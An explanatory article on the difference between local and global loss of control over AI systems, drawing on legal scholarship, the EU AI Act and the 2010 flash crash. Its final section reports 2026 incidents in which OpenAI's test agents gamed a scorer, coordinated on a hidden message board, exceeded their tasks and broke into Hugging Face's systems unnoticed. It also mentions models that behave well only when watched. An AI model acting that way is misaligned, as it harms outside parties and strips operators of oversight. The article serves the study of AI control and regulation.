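# Local and Global Loss of Control over Advanced AI

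## What the two control problems are

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) can be local or global. It is local when the people or organisations legally responsible for running and supervising an AI system can no longer redirect, constrain or stop it, though somebody else may still be able to. It is global when nobody can. The lawyer Matthew Scherer drew this distinction in a 2016 article on AI regulation, where he called the global case "general". John Danaher, an academic who writes on law, ethics and technology, named the two problems the "local control problem" and the "global control problem".

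In a made-up example, a delivery company uses an AI program, running on rented servers, to plan its routes and send instructions to its drivers. One night the program starts sending trucks to the wrong towns, and the company's staff can neither log in to correct it nor switch it off. The company has lost control locally, but the loss is not global because the firm that owns the servers can still cut the power. It would be global only if no one, including the server firm, the police and the government, could correct the program or switch it off.

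### Models, systems, agents and operators

An AI model, as most people now use the term, is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. During training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the program's outputs come close to what its makers want. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not its makers approve.

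An AI *system* is the whole working arrangement around a model. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, includes any hardware or software that hosts an AI, such as a robot, a program on one computer, or a program spread over a network. He deliberately defines AI itself loosely, as machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them, and admits that this is "blissfully circular". Because the definition is loose, his distinction applies to a stock-trading program as readily as to a machine smarter than any human.

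An AI *agent* is a system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human input. The delivery company's route planner is one. An *operator* runs a system and may not be the developer that trained the model. The delivery company, for example, may well have rented its model from a developer on another continent. Local law and their contract determine which of them is accountable for the agent. The *responsible operators* are whichever people or organisations have the legal duty to run and supervise the agent.

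Controlling a system is different from aligning it. A system is aligned with certain people when it pursues what they want it to pursue, and misaligned when it does not. Scherer illustrates misalignment with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Programmers give a machine the objective of minimising human suffering. Because humans find ways to suffer even in paradise, the machine's best way to meet this objective is to kill everyone. It does so because its objective differs from the one the programmers had in mind, not because it is malicious or fails to understand them.

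A misaligned system is under control if its programmers can switch it off, though they still have to fix it. A system that no one can control might also happen to do what the public would want, so Scherer allows that even a general loss of control need not endanger people. He says the law should require very powerful systems to remain subject to human control, aligned with the public interest, or both, which treats control and alignment as separate properties.

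### Why a lawyer needed the distinction

Scherer asked whether the law could wait to act until AI had done harm. *Ex ante* rules, such as product licensing and research oversight, apply before a product has hurt anyone. *Ex post* rules apply afterwards, and the most important are those of tort law, under which an injured person can sue for compensation. If *ex post* rules were enough, legislators could leave AI to the courts.

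He doubted that it was, partly because courts commonly hold a manufacturer liable for injuries it could reasonably have foreseen, while the designers of AI systems want them to find what people would not have thought of. Scherer's example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. In a large study of breast cancer, C-Path found that the supportive tissue around a tumour was a better guide to prognosis than the cancer cells were, contrary to prevailing medical thought. If an AI system did something equally unexpected but harmful, the victim might have nobody to sue if a court held that the system's experiences after it left its designers' hands were too unpredictable for them to be liable.

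Foreseeability is the easier problem. The law already has strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, and vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another has done. Danaher thinks legislators could extend both to cover AI, and he is probably right.

Control is harder, because liability rules don't give anyone a working way to turn the system off. People can lose control through something as ordinary as a corrupted file or a security breach, and Scherer warns that they may find it hard to regain if the system can learn and adapt. He distinguishes two kinds of loss. A loss of local control occurs when the system "can no longer be controlled by the human or humans legally responsible for its ...". A loss of general control occurs when the system "can no longer be controlled by any human".

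Scherer draws the distinction as a lawyer would, identifying the first group of people by their legal duty rather than by who built the system, owns it or knows the password. This makes sense because a court can order a person to pay or to stop, but cannot order a machine to do anything. After a local loss, the delivery company cannot obey an order to stop the system, but a judge can turn to the firm that owns the servers. After a general loss, nobody can obey such an order. The court can still award damages, but the system keeps running.

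Scherer does not state the argument in this form, but it fits his conclusion that problems of control may make ex post regulation ineffective, especially when a system poses a catastrophic risk. He adds that these problems do not make it harder to direct the development of AI beforehand. His proposal therefore relies heavily on certifying systems early, with lighter liability for the makers and operators of certified systems.

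### Danaher's names for the two problems

Danaher (2015) took up Scherer's argument in *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. The post sorts the obstacles to regulation into eight problems, apparently counting local and global control separately. In the text that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies later reposted, the Local Control Problem arises when a particular system escapes "the humans who have been assigned legal responsibility for controlling that system". The Global Control Problem arises "when an AI can no longer be controlled by any humans".

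Many readers will find the post as Danaher (2018), *Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, because the institute's copy is dated 27 September 2018, more than two years after Scherer's article came out in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. But the original is older, since its sequel, Danaher (2015), *Is Anyone Competent to Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, went up on 21 November 2015 and refers back to the eight problems. Scherer had posted a draft, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), on 31 May that year. The first post most likely appeared between those two dates, so Danaher was paraphrasing a draft. The definition in the printed article has "general". "Global", which pairs naturally with "local", may be Danaher's own word or may come from an earlier wording of Scherer's.

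Danaher's paraphrase of Scherer is close but not exact. Danaher refers to people who "have been assigned" responsibility for controlling the system, which suggests that someone must have given them the job. Scherer's phrase is better because it covers anyone whom the law holds responsible for operation and supervision, with or without an assignment. Just before the definitions, Danaher introduces the control problem more loosely as the case in which an AI escapes its human *makers*. This can mislead, since makers and operators may be different people. Suppose that the developer of the delivery company's model can shut it down remotely but the company cannot. If the company alone is legally responsible for running the agent, the loss of control is local even though the makers are still in control.

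Danaher likes the distinction because it puts little weight on how intelligent the AI is, and this reason still holds up. Both definitions depend on who can control the system, not on its abilities. Much of the debate about control in 2015 concerned superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Danaher thought this focus could obscure the trouble that much less able systems might cause once they were outside human control, locally or globally.

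In the IEET copy of the sequel, Danaher quotes a sentence from the draft on the purpose of Scherer's proposed statute on AI development: AI should be safe, secure, "susceptible to human control, and aligned with human interests". The draft already listed control and alignment as separate aims.

### What control is

Scherer and Danaher define loss of control but leave the meaning of control to common sense. The common-sense meaning, which works fairly well, is that a person controls a machine if they can redirect it, keep it within limits or stop it. Any one of these abilities is enough, so an operator who can only switch the machine off still has crude control. A person has lost control when they have lost all three abilities.

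Control is the ability of a person or group to redirect, constrain or stop an AI system within a stated time and at a stated cost. Common sense tends to leave out the time and the cost. Scherer points to trading programs that execute orders in nanoseconds, far too fast for anyone to intervene. The owner of such a program can switch it off within hours but cannot stop a single bad trade, so whether he is in control depends on how quickly he has to act. Similarly, a government that could stop a runaway program only by cutting off the whole country's electricity has some control, but might refuse to use it. A claim that somebody has lost control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the time and the cost, and much disagreement about whether a given incident was a "loss of control" arises because people assume different ones.

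In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think that the everyday sense is the wrong starting point. They complain that people who write about losing control of AI rarely say what control is. Scherer's passage, for example, doesn't. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals", excluding foregone conclusions, and to "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody has control over travelling faster than light, which is impossible, or winning an honest lottery, which is possible but not reliable. Nor does anyone control the sunrise by wanting it, since the sun will come up regardless.

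"Local and Global Loss of Control over Advanced AI" uses the term *entity* for whoever sets the goal, which may be one person, a company or something as loose as a research community. The entity's *system* is whatever it uses to reach the goal. The word is broader here than in "AI system" because it can include staff, rules and incentives as well as machines. The paper names four things that an entity needs to be in control. One of its running examples is a delivery company that wants to deliver parcels on time without losing money.

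Goal-setting requires the company to be able to change its goals as well as set them. Suppose bad weather closes a road, so a truckload can't arrive by the planned route. The company has to replace that sub-goal with another, such as sending the goods a different way, delivering late, or cancelling if the alternative would cost more than the job is worth. If management could only keep ordering the driver up the closed road, the company would lack control even though it had a goal.

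A working control loop has three parts, which Chin and colleagues call sensing, decision-making and intervention, and it repeats for as long as the goal matters. A delivery company, for example, finds out where its parcels are, decides what to do about the late ones, and acts. Its drivers have goals of their own, so it influences them mostly indirectly, by setting routes and schedules and offering a bonus for hitting a delivery target. The loop fails if any part fails, so good decisions don't help a company whose reports arrive a week late.

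**Requisite variety**, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances the surroundings produce. If one truck breaks down, the delivery company sends another. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers from working, it has effectively lost control of timely delivery, however good its management. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and only capacity that the system will actually use counts towards Ashby's requirement. Their example is a heating system powerful enough for a blizzard but configured never to run at full power. The delivery company's equivalent would be spare trucks that its own rules forbid anyone to use.

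**Goal alignment** means that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole, at least where the two interact. The company need not care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, but it must care whether he wants to keep the parcels. Suppose the company counts a parcel as delivered once the driver has scanned its barcode at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan the parcel there, keep it, and still earn his bonus, even though the company has failed in its goal of delivering the parcel.

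The last two requirements are in tension. Drivers with more freedom can handle more kinds of trouble on the road, but they also have more ways to work against their employer. If a company allows its drivers no discretion, they will obey, but they will also stop at the closed road and wait for instructions.

Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system that an entity might use to reach it. *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system is good enough to achieve it reliably, and no otherwise. An entity is in control of goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It can be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first.

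The everyday sense of controlling an AI agent is a special case of the wide definition. Let *g* be the goal "the AI agent stops within ten minutes of my order, at a cost of no more than a day's business". Being in control of *g* means controlling the agent in the everyday sense, with a specific time limit and maximum cost. The four requirements then become a checklist for keeping an off switch. Somebody must be able to decide that the agent should stop. Somebody must notice what it is doing in time and have a way to act. The means of stopping it must reach every machine on which it runs. The people and programs that carry out the order must not be working against it.

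The two definitions differ on what is worth controlling. Chin and colleagues care more about outcomes than about the agent. They compare the problem to a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. People might likewise keep every off switch working and still lose the power to get what they want. Chin and colleagues also think that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Their wide definition has the advantage of covering harms that involve no escape. For Scherer's purpose, the narrow definition is still the right one, because a regulator facing a runaway system needs to know who can stop it. A definition that also covers hunger, careers and humanity's goals is too broad to help her identify them.

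Their argument that control is always *somebody's*, and always at some *level*, carries over unchanged. When a truck skids, the driver loses control of it, but the company may not lose control of anything that matters to it, since another truck can finish the round. In their larger example, the *Titanic*, the crew could have lost control of four watertight compartments and kept the ship afloat, but the iceberg opened five. The company and the passengers who drowned lost their goal of a safe passage to New York. The survivors lost their luggage and their schedule but kept their higher goals of staying alive and reaching America. Anyone who says control was lost therefore needs to specify whose control it was, and of what. Scherer's two definitions specify whose control is lost.

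### The distinction as a schema

Let *a* be an AI system, *R* its responsible operators and *H* all human beings. For an organisation, read the people who act for it. Write C(*G*, *a*) to mean that a group of people *G*, acting together, can redirect, constrain or stop *a* within the stated time and at the stated cost. A group may have a single member. Then:

- **Local loss of control:** there is no group *G* within *R* such that C(*G*, *a*).
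- **Global loss of control:** there is no group *G* within *H* such that C(*G*, *a*).

Global loss entails local loss because the responsible operators are humans, so if no group of humans can control the system, no group of operators can. Local loss can occur without global loss. At the delivery company, for example, no one can stop the agent, but the firm that owns the servers can. Control by such outsiders is called *third-party control*, and the two kinds of loss differ only in whether it is possible.

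| Can the responsible operators control the system? | Can any other group of people? | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | Local only |
| No | No | Local and global |

The schema is defined in terms of groups because control sometimes requires more than one person. If shutting down the agent requires one password from the delivery company and another from the server firm, the company has lost local control, since no group made up only of its own people can stop the agent. The loss is not global, because the two firms can stop it together. A schema that counted only individuals would misclassify this case as a global loss of control, because no one person could stop the agent.

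The entailment from global to local loss also requires both claims to allow the same time and cost for stopping the system. If no human can stop a system within an hour, the loss is global by the standard of an hour. The operators may still be able to stop it within a month by visiting every data centre where it runs, and by the standard of a month they have not lost control even locally. This is not a counterexample to the entailment, because the two claims use different time limits.

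Both of Scherer's definitions of loss of control say that people can *no longer* control the system, which implies that they once could. Strictly, the schema describes an absence of control, which is a loss only for those who once had it. Operators who released a system they could never have stopped did not lose control of it. Chin and colleagues report that some critics reject talk of losing control of AI because people cannot lose what they never had. If the operators had control at the outset, a global loss is also a local loss in the full sense of the word.

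For "any human" to be in control, the schema requires only that someone can stop this particular system. A single engineer with the right access is enough, and so is a thief who has hijacked the agent and could call it off. Whether "humanity" is in control of its future is a fair question, but a separate and much broader one. Chin and colleagues treat humanity as a peculiar entity in its own right, with no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop.

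A global loss of control logically entails a local one, but the local loss need not come first, since operators and outsiders might lose control at the same moment. The schema also doesn't imply that local losses tend to grow into global ones, which only evidence about actual systems could show.

### A different use of "local" and "global"

"Local" and "global" also have another meaning in the AI safety literature. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, apply the terms to remedies. A local solution affects only one AI, such as aligning it or "boxing" it by sealing it off from the outside world. A global solution affects any AI that anyone on Earth might build. They sort global solutions into four families: nobody builds advanced AI; the first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others; many AIs police one another;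 or humans join with AI and become part of it. They object that most proposals are local, and that even a flawless method for one laboratory's AI would not affect an AI built by another laboratory.

Turchin and colleagues use "local" and "global" to describe how many AI systems a solution covers, while Danaher uses them to describe how many people have lost control. A perfect box around a single AI is a local solution, but it would prevent a global loss of control over that AI. A global loss of control can involve only one system, while every other AI behaves as its operators wish. Turchin and colleagues consider only AI at or above the human level and exclude narrow applications such as self-driving cars, whereas Scherer's definitions cover all AI.

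## How the people responsible for an AI lose control of it

### Who the responsible operators are

Whether a loss of control is local depends on who was legally responsible for the system. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, divides that responsibility mainly between two parties. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. If the delivery company bought its route planner from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer.

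The Act also uses the term "operator", but its definition includes importers and distributors. A wholesaler that imports the planner but never runs it is an operator under the Act, but not a responsible operator in Scherer's sense, because it has no duty to run or supervise anything.

The provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. These abilities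 are close to the ability to redirect, constrain or stop a system. A safe state matters because a route planner that halts by going silent leaves its drivers on the motorway without directions.

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the public authority that polices the market.

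None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them from their original dates in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Judging by the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Omnibus did not change the wording of the duty to assign oversight.

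Even then, the AI Act's rules may not apply to the delivery company. Its route planner may well fall outside the high-risk class, though it would be more likely to fall inside if it also decided which drivers get work. The company is still responsible for the planner under its contracts and ordinary negligence law, so the responsible operators of a system do not always have duties under the Act.

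### Who could stop one agent

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and runs it on its own machines. A software firm builds a route planner around that model, and a delivery company runs the planner on servers rented from a cloud host. A dispatcher gives the planner its orders each morning.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | How it might stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of the model | Refuse to run the model for this customer |
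| Software firm | Provider of the system | Withdraw the licence or send out a corrected version |
| Cloud host | None, if it only rents out servers | Cut the power |
| Delivery company | Deployer | Use the stop button or cancel the planner's passwords |
| Dispatcher | Possibly the person assigned to oversight | Use the stop button, if the company allows it |

The software firm makes the stop button and the delivery company supplies the dispatcher who presses it, so a failure by either can leave the other unable to stop the planner. A well-trained dispatcher is no help if the button doesn't work. If the law makes the software firm responsible for supervising the planner while it is in use, there is no local loss of control as long as the firm can still halt it.

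The parties may also disagree about who is responsible. Suppose the delivery company alters the planner to also pick drivers for dismissal. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for when it first assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The software firm will say that the alteration meets this definition and that the planner is no longer the product it sold. The delivery company will say that the firm advertised the planner as adaptable. While they argue, each has a reason to avoid taking charge.

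Sometimes nobody is responsible for an AI system. If the delivery company dissolves after paying its server bill a year ahead, the planner may go on sending instructions to people who no longer work there. This counts as local loss by default because there are no responsible operators to control the system, even though nobody lost a password and nothing broke. Such cases should be rare for ordinary businesses, since insolvency law usually puts someone in charge of a failed company's property. They are more likely when the owner was an informal group that gradually disbanded, or a person who died without telling anyone about the agent.

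The cloud host has the simplest way to stop the agent, but on a plain reading it has no role under the Act. It may not know what is running on its servers. Third parties who could control an agent therefore often have no duty to do so and no particular reason to monitor it.

### Malfunctions and break-ins

Scherer writes that people might lose control of an AI system because it malfunctions, its security is breached, computers are faster than people, or its programming is flawed. He mentions the first two only briefly.

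His examples of a malfunction are a corrupted file and physical damage to the equipment that supplies the system with information. Neither is a loss of control in itself. If a corrupted map leads the planner to send trucks to the wrong towns, the company can switch the planner off and reload the map. The company loses control only if the same fault also disables its means of correcting the planner, for instance if the damaged file also held the list of staff allowed to log in. The company can guard against this by keeping the off switch separate from the machinery it switches off.

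A fault may also stop the company from noticing that anything is wrong. Chin and colleagues describe several ways sensing can fail, including readings that are distorted, too coarse or too late, and sensors that fail completely. If the planner's dashboard freezes on last night's data, the dispatcher will see no reason to press the stop button, even though it works.

In a security breach, by contrast, someone takes control deliberately. An intruder who gets the administrator's password can change it, lock out the staff and give the planner new orders. The company has lost control, but the loss is only local because the intruder is human. (If a thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere, it is less clear whether the company has lost control, since it still controls its own copy.) The company will probably find a breach worse than a malfunction because an intruder, unlike a broken planner,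 may lock the staff out again after they get back in.

### Machine speed and the flash crash of 2010

Operators who have a working off switch and can see the problem clearly may still act too slowly. The best-documented example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of who traded what.

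The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it already held. The company could have had a person manage the sale, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but it chose a program that followed a simple rule. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

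The sales target was 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, so it would rise from 9,000 to 18,000 if trading doubled from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000. Trading often gets heavier when a market falls, so the rule could speed up the selling just as buyers were becoming scarce, when a human trader would probably have slowed down.

At first, other people's programs absorbed the sales. Some belonged to high-frequency traders, who buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much for long. Others bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market. But the short-term traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues studied never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb an order of 75,000. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level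 at the start of the day.

Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the last part of the fall to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). The price fell 12.75 points in roughly 500 milliseconds, partly because of *stop orders*, which are standing instructions to sell automatically once the price touches a set level. A stop order for 150 contracts took the price from 1062 to 1060.25. That set off more stop orders, which took it to 1059, where another order for 150 contracts took it to 1056. More stop orders were due to execute next.

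The exchange had a safeguard against this kind of chain. If stop orders were about to move the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange's computers would stop matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, though traders could still place, change or cancel orders. The safeguard took effect at 2:45:28. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1097.

Nobody could have intervened by hand in that half-second, so for that time the owners of the programs had lost control of what the programs were doing together, although each program was following its instructions. The fund could presumably still have switched its own program off within minutes, but it did not. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

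The exchange succeeded because it did not need anyone to react. The pause counts as human control, even though no human triggered it, because people at the exchange had chosen the six points and the five seconds beforehand. It was also third-party control, because the exchange was not responsible for running the fund's program. The exchange only briefly closed the market through which the program acted, without switching the program off or correcting it.

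It had no power outside its own market. While the E-mini recovered, some individual shares kept falling, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in several of these shares, but Duffy believed that orders then went to other venues without a comparable safeguard. In twenty minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

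Duffy had an obvious interest in praising his own exchange's safeguard, but the regulators' staff also found that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The mutual fund's role is more open to dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention that Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund never placed orders priced to trade immediately, while another study found that half of its sell orders were set to trade immediately at whatever price was available. Even if Nanex is right, the cascade of stop orders was too fast for people to interrupt.

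Scherer observes that bad share trades can, at least in theory, be reversed, but some of what fast systems do will be irreversible. The 2010 crash also suggests a weakness in relying on a stop button. The AI Act's oversight rule has a person intervene or interrupt the system, but in 2010 that person would have been too late. A system that can do serious harm in half a second needs an automatic stop, with limits that people set in advance.

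### Flawed programming and learned goals

Scherer finds flawed programming the most interesting of his four causes, because a loss of control could then be "the direct but unintended consequence of a conscious design choice". Suppose the planner's designers want it to keep directing drivers when it loses contact with head office, which is sensible because phone networks fail. One night the planner goes wrong and the staff try to stop it by cutting its connection. The planner can't distinguish this from a network failure, so it carries on from the copies stored on the drivers' phones. The company has lost control without any breakdown or attack, because a feature worked as intended.

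Design choices that cause a loss of control should interest regulators as well, though Scherer does not make this point. Unlike a future break-in, a design choice exists before the product goes on sale, so an inspector might find it by asking what happens when the connection fails.

People who are short of time tend to settle for a solution that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". A computer can search far more of the possibilities, so designers value the unexpected answers it finds. Scherer points out that designers may therefore intend a system to behave unforeseeably in general without intending any particular thing it does.

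Learning could make lost control harder to regain for at least two reasons, neither of which Scherer gives. First, the staff's knowledge of the system goes out of date, because the planner they have to correct in June has changed since they tested it in January. Second, restoring the January version may not help, because it may learn the same bad habits again from the same roads and drivers. This is less of a problem with the many current models whose weights don't change during use, but an agent built on such a model can still keep notes and files that alter what it does the next day.

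Scherer's account of objectives fits today's models less well. He wrote that an AI's initial programming determines its objectives and any later changes to them. This describes a program whose objective somebody has written down. Developers of today's models mostly reward good outputs during training and then judge from the model's behaviour what it has learned to pursue, and they can be wrong. If the shortest route was also the cheapest in every training example, a route planner meant to save money may have learned to minimise distance instead, and nobody will notice until a short route has an expensive toll. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

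A planner that wastes money on tolls is still under the company's control. The danger comes when correcting a system would interfere with what it pursues and the system is capable enough to prevent the correction. Several developers now plan for this possibility. Chin and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety policy discusses models that could undermine human control, and that xAI's 2025 policy includes measuring deception. Meta's 2026 policy lists "evaluation awareness" and "monitor awareness", roughly a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing or watching it. A model with these abilities might behave well only under observation, in which case the operators' reports would be falsely reassuring.

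Policies like these are evidence only of what developers think could happen. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how often it does.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

A company can also lose control because nobody is really supervising the AI. The IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, described this problem in an article on what smaller firms were likely to miss before the original August 2026 deadline. When asked to show that they had assigned human oversight, teams pointed to an organisational chart and assumed that was enough. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a count, but it is believable. A name on a chart doesn't show whether the dispatcher can log in at night, can recognise a bad plan, or is allowed to halt a fleet of trucks without calling a manager first.

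Even a real supervisor may stop paying attention. The AI Act calls the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output "automation bias", and the European Commission's text requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, since a dispatcher who has read three hundred sound plans will probably skim the next one. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a specialist complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea", as though they could stop worrying about a system once someone had looked it over.

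The Omnibus has also relaxed a related rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Act still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but it now requires fairly little of the people who operate most other systems.

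A company whose oversight existed only on paper may never have had control of its AI. In that case, the remedy cannot be to restore an earlier arrangement.

### The responsibility gap

It is hard to say who should answer for what a system did when nobody could have foreseen or prevented it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and have enough control over it. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning in use, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to meet that condition. The machine cannot bear the responsibility either, which leaves nobody responsible.

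Scherer makes a legal version of the same argument when he worries that victims might have nobody to sue. He has in mind the doctrine of *superseding cause*, a later event that contributed so much to the harm that it would be unfair to make even a careless defendant pay.

In the post that the IEET republished, Danaher responds by proposing to extend strict and vicarious liability to AI. Strict liability fits better because it would treat the delivery company much as the law may treat the keeper of a dangerous animal. Vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for harm their employees cause, normally requires that the employee did something legally wrong. It is unclear what that would mean for a program, so legislators would have to adapt the rule. Scherer's proposal already uses strict liability, which he would apply to the makers and operators of AI systems that lack official certification.

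This answers the worry about compensation fairly well, provided that the defendant still exists and has money. It is a weaker answer to Matthias's philosophical point, because a defendant can pay for harm without being to blame for it. Legislators can probably accept that, since victims mostly need the money, and a company that expects to pay whatever happens has a good reason to test its stop button beforehand.

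Deployers can be liable for a system they are unable to stop, and a legal duty to stop it doesn't give them that ability. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to suspend the use of one that appears to present a risk, but a deployer who has lost control can't comply. The requirement to tell the provider and the authorities may then be the useful part of the deployer's duty, since one of them may be able to stop the system or know who can.

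## Cases from 2026 in which operators lost control

In 2026, several AI developers admitted that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. In the best-documented case, the company under attack cut off the agents a week before the developer discovered that the agents were its own.

None of the cases was a global loss of control, because the agents always depended on computers or accounts that somebody could still shut off. It is harder to say which were local losses, because the developers could often have stopped their agents within hours if they had known what was going on. It is sensible to count a case as a local loss if the responsible operators either couldn't stop the agent before it harmed somebody else or didn't know in time that they needed to.

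### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had trained the agents' models and was running the test itself, so it was the responsible operator.

Two long accounts of the attack came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report on its own failure, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote it after six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text.

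The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its products' safeguards to see the models' full ability. It still tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both limits.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Agents that could not solve a task often looked for a way to cheat. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. In a post summarising its findings, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

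OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them found a makeshift message board on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a figure that OpenAI accepts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Most of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

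OpenAI had given each agent its own task, but the agents took direction from one another on the board. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Many attacked Hugging Face even though they had written in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task.

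OpenAI says that the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main purpose was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The second explanation is more convincing, because the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the board. They held back because they assumed, from a published paper about the test, that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so a good part of the attack was apparently an attempt to defeat a check that was not running.

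### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The heads of incident response still did not understand the board's significance in early July |
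| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator rights over the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
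| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files that the agents had stored elsewhere | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved |

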